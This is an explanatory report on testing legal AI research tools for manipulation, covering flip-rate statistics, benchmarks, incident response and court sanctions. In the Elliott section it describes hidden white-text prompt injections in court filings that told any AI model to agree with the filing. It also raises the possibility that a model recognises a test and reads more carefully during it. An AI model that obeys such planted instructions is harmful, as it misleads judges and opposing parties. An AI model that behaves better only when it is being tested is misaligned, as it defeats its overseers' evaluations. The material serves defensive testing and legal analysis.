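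Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, offer a simpler way to locate errors. They count an answer as a hallucination if the retrieved passages don't support it. If the passages support a wrong answer, they count it as a retrieval error when the labelled passage was not retrieved and a reasoning error when it was. This works for ordinary mistakes, but an answer that repeats the landlord's claim about settled law would count as supported because the claim appears in the brief. The test therefore needs a separate measure for the controlling source.

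Suppose the clerk's question about a tenant two months in arrears produces a flip. The test collection contains the lease but no briefs, and the lease gives its schedules the same force as its clauses. The logs show:

| Stage | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Both provisions complete | Both provisions complete |
| Chunking | Rule and exception in one chunk | Rule in chunk 31, exception in chunk 88 |
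| Search | Shared chunk ranked first | Rule ranked first, exception twelfth |
| Model's input (top five chunks) | Rule and exception | Rule only |
| Source cited | Clauses 14.1 and 14.4 | Clause 14.1 |
| Answer | The tenant may not renew | The tenant may renew |

The versions first differ at chunking, but the system could still have retrieved both chunks. The exception was lost when the search ranked it twelfth and the system passed only five chunks to the model. To confirm this, the tester adds chunk 88 to the model's input by hand and repeats the question. If the answer changes to no, the builder should repair retrieval, for example with the reverse index of cross-references. If the answer is still yes, the model has a separate problem that better retrieval alone won't fix.

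### Counting changed answers

Suppose that in a test of 200 independent pairs, the answer changes in 18. It moves toward the side the manipulated version favors in 14 pairs and away from it in four. The flip rate is 9%, and the net movement toward the favored side is 10 answers, or five percentage points.

If the manipulation had no effect, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4:

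$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{18}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.031$$

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the manipulation probably had some effect. However, if the tester tried four features and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of features, which gives 0.0125, and this result would not meet it.

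A test can also easily miss a real effect. If the true rates were 7% toward the favored side and 2% away from it, a test of 200 pairs would miss the effect about 40% of the time. McNemar's test also doesn't detect changes that cancel out. If nine answers changed in each direction, the p-value would be 1 even though the flip rate was 9%. The tester should therefore also report the flip rate and compare it with the rate for identical copies.

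A test with no changed answers does not prove that the true flip rate is zero. For 100 independent pairs, the highest rate $f$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-f)^{100} = 0.05$$

so $f$ is about 3%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of pairs. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 pairs without a single change.

Grading errors matter when the rates are this low. Butler and Butler used GPT-5.2 to grade answers, including its own, and put its grading accuracy at 99% after an internal review. At that accuracy, about four of the 400 answers in a 200-pair test would have the wrong grade. A lawyer should therefore review every apparent flip and a sample of the pairs that seem unchanged, without knowing which version produced each answer.

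### Why 100 pairs may be worth far fewer

These calculations assume that each pair is a separate piece of evidence. Asking about the same pair ten times mostly shows how much the model's answers vary on that pair. Vals AI submitted each question at least three times to reduce this variation, but its sample was still 200 questions, not 600. In a matched test, the tester can run each version five times, take the majority answer and count the pair once.

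Ten questions about one lease are not independent either, because the same bad cut can spoil all of them. Suppose the 100 pairs consist of ten questions about each of ten leases. With $m$ questions per lease and a correlation of $\rho$ between results from the same lease, 100 pairs are worth roughly

$$\frac{100}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, that is about 18 pairs, and a test with no changes would only limit the flip rate to about 15%, not 3%.

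The earlier result can lose its statistical significance in the same way. If the 18 changed answers came from eight leases, with answers moving toward the favored side for five leases and away from it for three, counting each lease once would give a p-value of 0.73. Leases written from one template may need to count as a single lease.

Butler and Butler put the same 100 questions to six combinations of search and answering models, and group the answers by question when they calculate uncertainty. A tester can similarly group results by document.

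### What existing benchmarks measure

*LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Alami, 2024) is the best-known legal retrieval benchmark, built from 714 non-disclosure agreements, merger agreements, commercial contracts and privacy policies. Each of its roughly 6,900 questions describes a document and asks about one of its terms. The correct result is a range of characters in the original file. Besides recall, the benchmark reports precision, the share of retrieved characters that fall within the correct range.

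Measuring how closely the returned text matches the correct passage is more exact than checking whether the search found the right document, but a search can score well and still miss an exception. In one example, the correct passage runs from character 51,520 to character 52,804. Splitting the document into plain 500-character chunks would divide this passage among three of them. A search that returned only the first two would have 76% recall and 98% precision. If the last 304 characters contained an exception, the model would not receive it.

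LegalBench-RAG also leaves out much of what a matched test needs. It supplies plain text files, so it doesn't test extraction, and it doesn't grade answers. The answer to each question is in a single document. The benchmark contains no briefs, judgments or planted hostile documents. Molfetta and colleagues add that it doesn't test whether a provision is still in force.

The published scores also need care. Pipitone and Alami say that a splitter designed to keep paragraphs and sentences together performed best, but their tables show it with 26.3% recall over the first eight chunks, compared with 34.5% for plain 500-character chunks. The 34.5% figure doesn't match its components, which average 31.9%. Singh and colleagues misread a drop from 61% to 48% as the effect of a reranker. Both figures come from results with the reranker, 61% for the top 64 chunks and 48% for the top 32. For the top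 64, the tables show 62.2% without the reranker and 61.1% with it, which is weak evidence that reranking does harm.

Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. Legal RAG Bench tests both retrieval and answers, with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The best embedding model found the labelled passage for 86% of questions, against 52% and 53% for the other two, and average accuracy rose from about 75% to 94%. The benchmark's creators, Butler and Butler, founded the company that makes the best model, so an independent repeat would be valuable. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) has 532 questions on Canadian case law and warns that automatic scoring penalizes a system for finding a different document that is also relevant. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) uses bar exam questions and questions on housing statutes. These benchmarks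 measure ordinary performance and are not designed to show the effect of layout.

### Robustness tests from 2025 and 2026

The study by Chen and colleagues is the nearest published equivalent to a matched-document test, but it changes the facts and arguments in Chinese criminal cases rather than document layout. The changes that should have made no difference included inapplicable statutes, irrelevant expert opinions and instructions to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 kept the same prediction in only 5.7% of these tests. The researchers' own system, LexGuard, checks the model's proposals against statutes translated into formal rules and kept the same prediction in 26.0%.

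Those figures imply flip rates of 94.3% and 74.0%, but they are weak evidence of how often moving a footnote would change an answer. Many of the edits were deliberate attacks. Each prediction was also a set of statutes, so adding one article to the set probably counted as a change. On edits that should have mattered, GPT-5.2's prediction changed in 74.3% of tests and LexGuard's in 83.5%. The researchers define this measure to count any change, including a change to another wrong answer, so they score the correctness of the statutes separately.

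Evidence from other fields covers more of the retrieval process. *RARE* (2025) tests general RAG systems by removing the answer from a passage, or by translating it into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning. A legal tester could adapt the first method by deleting an exception. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), a study of health questions, a single document of the most misleading kind reduced GPT-5's agreement with the correct answer to 2.6%. That test measures the effect of false content, whereas a matched legal pair keeps the content the same.

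### Independent tests of commercial products

Nobody seems to have published an independent audit that uses matched documents to test a commercial legal product. PromptArmor tested Vincent with a hostile document to look for a security flaw, but did not measure how often legal answers changed.

The general evaluations have a different weakness, which is that vendors can choose whether to appear in them. Vals AI did not show vendors the questions in its October 2025 study, and lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had produced them. But each vendor could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public.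 The published scores may therefore overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

An earlier Vals AI study tested CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver across seven tasks, including questions about documents. LexisNexis withdrew, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), the company said a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date. If so, customers could not rely on the analysis for the upgraded product.

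Buyers therefore have to run their own tests. Magesh and colleagues preregistered their study, recording their plan before they collected results, and buyers can do the same. A buyer who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can easily choose one that the preferred product has already met.

### Acceptance criteria

The criteria below are proposals, since there seems to be no accepted standard for this kind of test. A builder can inspect every stage of the system, but a buyer may see only the answer and its citations.

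| What to check | Builder's criterion | Buyer's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Every marked rule and exception is complete and in order | The product can quote every marked exception exactly when asked |
| Model's input | The exception is present in at least 98% of cases for both versions | The vendor shows which passages the model received |
| Source | Every answer about the lease cites the lease | The same |
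| Changes that should matter | At least 95% of the new answers are correct | The same |
| Changes that should not matter | At most two changed answers in 124 independent pairs | The same, with a contractual right to repeat the test |

Two changes in 124 pairs would show with 95% confidence that the true flip rate is below about 5%. A buyer could make the same claim after 59 pairs with no changes, but the smaller test is more likely to reject a good product. A system with a true flip rate of 1% would pass the smaller test 55% of the time and the larger one 87% of the time.

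The larger test requires 1,240 answers if the tester runs each version five times. A lawyer would also need 31 hours, at 15 minutes per pair, to confirm that the changes have no legal effect. A firm that uses the product only to find documents for a lawyer to read might reasonably accept a smaller test or a higher flip rate.

If the product passes on flips but fails on overall accuracy, the buyer should still reject it. A buyer who can't see the retrieved passages can still measure flips, but will have to rely on the vendor to find out what causes them.

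### When to test again

A result applies only to the configuration that the tester used. These events call for a retest:

| Change | First stage to check |
|---|---|
| New parser or OCR software | Extraction |
| New chunk size, overlap or splitting method | Chunking |
| New embedding model, reranker or number of retrieved chunks | Model's input |
| New answering model or prompt | Citation and answer, first with saved passages |
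| New type of document or a much larger collection | Extraction for new types, search results for a larger collection |
| Vendor upgrade without details | All stages that the buyer can see |

The tester should always finish with the full set of pairs, because components can affect one another. When GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in Butler and Butler's tests, the share of answers supported by the retrieved passages fell by 9 to 10 percentage points with two embedding models but did not detectably change with the third. A builder who had tried the new answering model with only the third embedding model would have missed the drop. Buyers should ask for a contract term requiring notice of such changes, since a vendor can replace a model without changing the product's name.

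### How a test can mislead

Artificial documents are usually too simple. The controlled cases in Chen and colleagues' study average 135 Chinese characters, compared with 654 and 889 in its two sets of real cases. Small collections also make retrieval easier. All of Pipitone and Alami's published results come from a reduced set of 72 documents, while a law firm may have hundreds of thousands. The best test documents are probably filings from closed matters, used with permission and with the names changed, loaded into a collection of normal size.

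Test questions can reveal their own answers. When Molfetta and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the answer options from three sets of multiple-choice legal exams, it still chose the right answer 65.4% of the time. Matched tests should use open questions, and the correct answers should not follow a pattern. If every exception in the test defeats the tenant's claim, a system could do well by always siding with the landlord.

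Builders also tend to fix the failures they have seen. After the clause 14.4 example fails, a builder might write a rule that links any clause containing "does not apply" to the clause it mentions. The example would then pass, but the system could still miss an exception beginning with "save where". Builders can see public benchmarks, so someone outside the development team should keep a separate set of pairs hidden until the final test and replace any that the builders have seen.

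A model might also recognize the test and read more carefully than usual. Invented party names, repeated questions and a collection full of oddly placed exceptions could reveal the test. The tester can make this less likely by using realistic documents and mixing the test questions with ordinary ones. As a further check, the tester can take real questions that the system has already answered, move one exception in a copy of the file, and ask the same questions again, word for word.

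## Responding when manipulation is suspected

When a filing from a real opponent seems to have changed an answer, the operator has concerns that don't arise in a test: the file may be evidence, the sender may be innocent, and colleagues may already have relied on the answer. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, the lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) advise companies to have a tested incident plan that covers keeping prompts and logs, isolating the tool and sending any notices that laws or contracts require. They give this only one bullet point, so the details below are inferences from court practice and the technical findings in earlier sections.

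### What to do, in order

1. Preserve the original file and the logs. Besides the file and its hash, keep the question, the retrieved passages and their scores, the full prompt, the answer and the version of each component. Suspend any automatic deletion of logs, and ask the vendor in writing to do the same. Nobody should click on a link found in hidden text.
2. Reproduce the effect. In a separate copy of the system, ask the same question several times with the original document and several times with a version that lacks the suspicious feature.
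3. Rule out conversion errors. Compare the page with the extracted text, try a second extractor, and load an unrelated document with a similar layout. If the system also loses footnotes from the firm's own memos, the software is the likelier culprit.
4. Isolate the document. Remove its chunks, any summaries of it and any saved answers from the search system, but let lawyers go on reading the original. If other people are using the system, put a temporary block on the document straight after step 1.
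5. Recheck the answers that used it. Search the logs for every answer whose input included the document, not only those that cited it, because a passage can influence an answer without appearing in the citations. Start with answers that someone has put in a filing, in advice to a client or in a calendar of deadlines.
6. Tell the responsible lawyer or the court. In a law firm, the lawyer in charge of the case decides whether to inform the client, the insurer or the judge. A judge's clerk should go to the judge. The report should describe what the file contains and what changed, without calling it fraud.
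7. Let the other side respond. Give the sender the page, the text in question and the test result, and ask for the original word-processor file. The firm can usually do this without handing over its own questions to the system, which may be privileged.

Step 2 doesn't need many runs if the result is clear. Suppose five runs with the tenant's original brief all answer that the tenant may renew, and five with the edited brief all answer that he may not. If the edit made no difference, the probability that five answers of each kind would divide so neatly, in either direction, is

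$$\frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.8\%$$

If each set instead splits four to one, in opposite directions, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time, so the operator needs more runs. Even a clear result shows only that the feature affects this system's answer, not why the author used it.

If the firm has already told a court something false, it should correct the statement as soon as it knows, without waiting for the sender's explanation, and leave any accusation against the sender for later. In American federal courts, a party seeking sanctions under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure must usually serve the motion on the other side and allow 21 days to withdraw or correct the challenged filing. A judge who suspects manipulation should notify both parties rather than inquire privately, so that both can respond.

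### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. of the Connecticut Superior Court imposed a sanction two weeks after a suspicious filing. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. The chief clerk had refused his request for a default, which is a ruling against a defendant who has failed to take a required step in the case. On July 24, 2026, Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default".

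Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the decision at length. The plaintiff, Elliott, put white text in "tiny-point type" under the motion's heading and again at the end, so that a model would receive it several times. The text instructed any AI model to agree with the filing and work toward undoing the clerk's refusal. A second filing repeated part of the text.

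Accounts differ on the details. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) gives the type size as 3 points and says someone working for the court noticed extra white space. According to *A Pro Se Party Tried Prompt Injection. The Court Was Not Amused* (eDiscovery Today, 2026), the judge noticed it himself, and Bush and Gray add that he was reading on paper. The court's order, as Koebler quotes it, attributes the discovery only to "the Court", which could mean the judge or his staff.

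On July 31, Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing on August 4, and specifically warned him against concealing text. Elliott then filed another document with hidden text, this time mostly nonsense. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more, one with a hidden greeting and the other with a hidden link to a video. The judge didn't click the link but asked Elliott where it led, and Elliott said it was a Nosferatu video.

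(Koebler identifies the video as a Nosferatu scene from *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When eDiscovery Today had ChatGPT summarize the ruling, the summary mentioned SpongeBob, and the site mocked the error because the ruling never does. If Koebler is right, ChatGPT's claim was unsupported by the document but true.)

At the hearing, Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Some earlier orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He called the later messages a joke. He also told Koebler that either the court used no AI and nothing would happen, or an AI system would encounter the instruction and the audit would succeed.

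This leaves out the most worrying outcome, that a system would follow the instruction unnoticed. An audit also didn't require asking for a favorable result, since a harmless hidden phrase would have shown whether software was reading the file. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that Spader did not find the explanation credible.

The judge reasoned that a filing addresses both the court and the opponent, so both must be able to see what the filer wrote. He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side addresses the judge without the other's knowledge. Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible text that the defendant could answer. Spader took his decision to hide the text as evidence of a malicious purpose.

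Spader also ruled that the attempt was wrong even though it had failed. The Connecticut Judicial Branch does not use AI to review or decide filings, and he had denied the underlying motion after reading a printed copy. But the hidden text targeted any AI tool a reader might use, and those readers included the defendant's lawyers. Zeller, in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions*, quotes Spader comparing the attempt to a concealed lie, which is still wrong if its intended victim never sees it.

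In practice, a rule against only successful manipulation would also rarely catch anyone, because people tend to notice the attempts that fail.

Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically and ordered him to file on paper, in person, at the clerk's office. He imposed no fine and let the case continue. He called this the narrowest measure that would reliably work, and it fits the conduct because paper has no text layer. *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) reports that he indicated a first offense might have earned a "no harm, no foul" response, but that repeating it after a warning called for a firmer one.

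This appears to be the first American decision imposing sanctions for a prompt injection aimed at a court. It comes from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

### The Brazilian ruling

Spader found no American precedent and used a Brazilian case as an illustration. On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, decided *Elisandro Martins de Barros v. Renato Ribeiro de Lima*. Two lawyers had hidden white text in a petition to manipulate the AI system the court used on filings. The system, Galileu, raised an alert and blocked the text.

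According to Bush and Gray, the court fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,000, and referred them for professional discipline. As in Connecticut, the court discovered the text before it had influenced any decision.

The Brazilian filers may have received the heavier penalty because they were lawyers, with professional duties that Elliott did not have, although legal systems also punish misconduct differently. Mondaq reports that Spader considered it immaterial that only the Brazilian court used AI, because Elliott's instructions were addressed to any AI tool a reader might use.

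Spader disclosed that he had used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian decision. He based the sanction on Connecticut law and the court's inherent authority, so a translation error would probably not affect the result.

### How the duty of candor applies to visible text

Neither case offers lawyers much guidance on string citations, footnotes or emphatic headings. Both courts imposed sanctions for hidden instructions, and Spader's main objection was that the other side could not see or answer them. That objection does not apply to the landlord's heading about settled law, which anyone can see and answer.

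Other duties do apply to visible text. Under Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adapted, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court and must correct any material one they made earlier. The lawyer must also disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the opponent has not done so. Rule 8.4 prohibits dishonesty and deceit more generally. Federal Rule 11 covers carelessness, since anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The Connecticut federal court's *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research* (2025) states that Rule 11 applies fully to people without lawyers.

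The table applies these duties to the lease dispute.

| What the filing contains | Example | How the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The landlord cites *Grant v. Moss*, which a chatbot invented | Knowing use breaches the duty of candor, and careless use can still lead to sanctions |
| Unsupported citation | The landlord cites *Harrow v. Bell* on late rent, which the case never mentions | The same duties apply, but the court first has to decide whether the lawyer's reading is arguable |
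| Misleading layout | The tenant's brief puts clause 14.4 in a late footnote | There is no false statement, so a breach depends on proof of deceit or on another rule, such as a requirement that a term be conspicuous |
| Ordinary advocacy | Each side opens with its best argument under an emphatic heading | This is allowed if the brief states the law accurately and discloses the adverse authority it has to |

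The response to a suspect citation depends largely on what the lawyer knew. According to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs*, the Connecticut Supreme Court attributed seven ChatGPT errors in a lawyer's filings to negligence and ordered the lawyer to take further training. Spader distinguished Elliott's conduct from that kind of mistake because Elliott had acted deliberately.

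An unsupported citation can also start as a software error. A New York appeals court, quoted in the New York State Bar Association's *New York State Law Digest* (2026), noted that generative AI may cite a real case but misrepresent its holding, often in the user's favor. A lawyer who gets such a misreading from a chatbot has not necessarily lied, but is in a much worse position if they leave it in the brief after the opponent points out the mistake.

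The phrase "settled law" falls between the second and last rows. If several courts have enforced arrears clauses and none has refused, calling the point settled may be a permissible exaggeration. But if the landlord's lawyer knows that a court whose decisions bind the judge has ruled the other way, calling it settled is a false statement of law.

The layout case is the hardest. The tenant's footnote discloses clause 14.4 to the court, and the lease is attached. A duty to disclose gives little guidance on how prominent the disclosure must be. If the lawyer had written in the main text that the right to renew had no exceptions, the later footnote would not excuse the false statement.

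Contracts differ slightly because there may be no court to which the lawyer owes a duty of candor. A lawyer negotiating a contract still must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to the other side. But putting an exception in a schedule is normal drafting, and a counterparty who signs without reading the schedule will often be bound by the exception.

### Should courts sanction visible text built to mislead software?

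Suppose the tenant's lawyer had loaded drafts of the brief into several popular legal products, moving the footnote until each one produced the answer that the tenant may renew. Every word of the brief would be visible and true, and the rulings above don't decide whether this would be misconduct.

The argument for sanctions starts from Spader's reasoning that the attempt itself is wrong. The lawyer has designed the document to affect people one way and software another. The landlord can read the footnote but cannot see how its position affects the judge's research tool, so he has no reason to respond to it. Intake checks for hidden text won't catch the footnote because it is visible. If courts punish only concealment, anyone who wants to manipulate an AI system has an incentive to do it with visible text.

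The first objection is that the opponent has a fair chance to reply to visible text. The landlord's lawyer can tell the judge to read clause 14.4. Spader expressly left room for litigants to address AI openly, and his comparison with ex parte communication depends on concealment, so it would not support extending his ruling to ordinary words on the page.

A broad ban would also be hard to obey. A lawyer can't know how every product splits a document, and a layout that works well in one may lose an exception in another. Writing with software in mind often helps, as when a lawyer uses clear headings and repeats a clause number so that a passage makes sense by itself. If courts treated this as suspicious, lawyers might write worse briefs to avoid accusations.

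Accusations of manipulation could also lead to expensive side disputes. A party whose AI tool produced a bad answer could blame the other side's formatting and demand to see its drafts, many of which would be privileged. People without lawyers would be especially vulnerable to such accusations because their filings are often badly organized for innocent reasons.

The objections justify a high standard of proof, but not complete immunity. A sensible rule would require evidence that the filer meant to mislead a reader's software, such as messages about testing layouts against it, and that the layout served no reasonable purpose for human readers. An odd footnote and a wrong answer from the software would not be enough. In most cases, the better remedy would be to let the opponent point out the missing exception and to fix the software. False statements would not need this rule because existing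 duties already cover them.

### Rules on AI output and AI input

Connecticut adopted a rule on generative AI only weeks before Elliott's filing, but it addresses a different danger, unverified AI output in court documents. Section 4-9 of the state's Practice Book, which took effect on June 23, 2026, requires anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a court document to independently verify every citation, legal authority and piece of evidence the AI produces. A party that fails to do so can lose the case through a nonsuit or default judgment, Mealey's reports in *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The rule makes the filer solely responsible and does not require the court or its clerks to check for compliance.

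The rule's definition of generative AI lists products by name, including Google Bard and Neeva, which were already out-of-use names. It also covers "similar technology", so the outdated names shouldn't create much of a loophole.

Spader concluded that the rule's duty to verify does not cover someone who manipulates the input to another person's tool. However, *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026) quotes another provision of the rule, under which every filer represents that they have made good-faith efforts to comply with the rule itself, all other rules of practice and any applicable Connecticut law on the use of generative AI. Spader found Elliott's conduct incompatible with this good-faith certification and with the one in section 4-2(b), which covers signatures. He combined those provisions with the court's inherent authority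 over its own proceedings.

The gap affects honest readers as well. Suppose the landlord's lawyer uses AI to read the tenant's brief. She has to verify any case from the AI's answer that she puts into her own filing. But if she relies on the answer only to advise her client to settle, section 4-9 doesn't apply because she has filed nothing, though her ordinary duty of competence still does. The state's appellate courts have since published their own AI rules, which add grounds for sanctions, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*.

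The EU's AI Act deals with input more directly, but it regulates those who supply and use AI systems, not the people who file documents. Annex III classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt. A law firm's private research tool would not normally be high-risk under Annex III, because it isn't intended to assist a court.

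Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to exploit weaknesses and alter their output. Where appropriate, the protective measures must cover inputs designed to make a model err. White text containing instructions to the model fits this description well.

It is less clear whether a visible footnote would fall under the Act's cybersecurity provision. The tenant's lawyer is entitled to file a brief but not to tamper with the court's software, and the Act doesn't say how to treat a brief that might also tamper with it. Even if the footnote falls outside that provision, the general duties of accuracy and robustness should give a provider reason to test whether its system loses exceptions, though they don't require perfect answers.

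These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that entered into force on July 27 delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, including those for courts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A European court that buys such a system before then should put the protections in the contract instead of relying on the Act.

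### Who is responsible for a manipulated answer

A lawyer who gives a court a manipulated answer is responsible for it, even if someone else caused the error. This is a clear inference from lawyers' general duties, but none of the rulings discussed here involved a lawyer misled by an opponent's document. Spader wrote that lawyers and self-represented parties must review both what they put into AI systems and what comes out. He named an opponent's documents, witness statements and expert reports as possible sources of corrupted output.

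A defective tool is not much of an excuse for a false statement to a court. In November 2025, the federal court in Connecticut sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained fabricated citations from Descrybe.AI, a product sold for legal research (*Sanctions Order*, 2025). An opponent's manipulation would make a lawyer more sympathetic, especially if the firm had screened the file and corrected the mistake quickly, but the statement would still be false.

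Bush and Gray warn that failing to screen documents or verify important answers may breach the duty of competence under Model Rule 1.1. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 extend responsibility to lawyers who manage others. If an assistant runs the search, the supervising lawyer needs to have explained how to check the result. Depending on the contract, the vendor may owe the firm compensation if the product did not work as promised, but that is separate from the lawyer's duty to the court. The person who planted the text can also face sanctions, even if the lawyer was careless.

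Judges remain responsible for their decisions in the same way. Spader used Westlaw's AI features to check his authorities in Elliott's case, and said the judgment and reasoning were still his own. If a manipulated answer had already influenced an order, the judge would need to tell both sides and hear their views on whether to change the order.

The amount of checking should depend on the consequences. Alston & Bird, a law firm, recommends comparing AI answers with the original files and being wary of overconfident claims. It also quotes Spader's advice to ask these tools to test a position as readily as to advance it. For the lease, the clerk could ask for the strongest arguments for and against renewal. She should read all of clause 14 in the lease itself before anyone relies on either answer.
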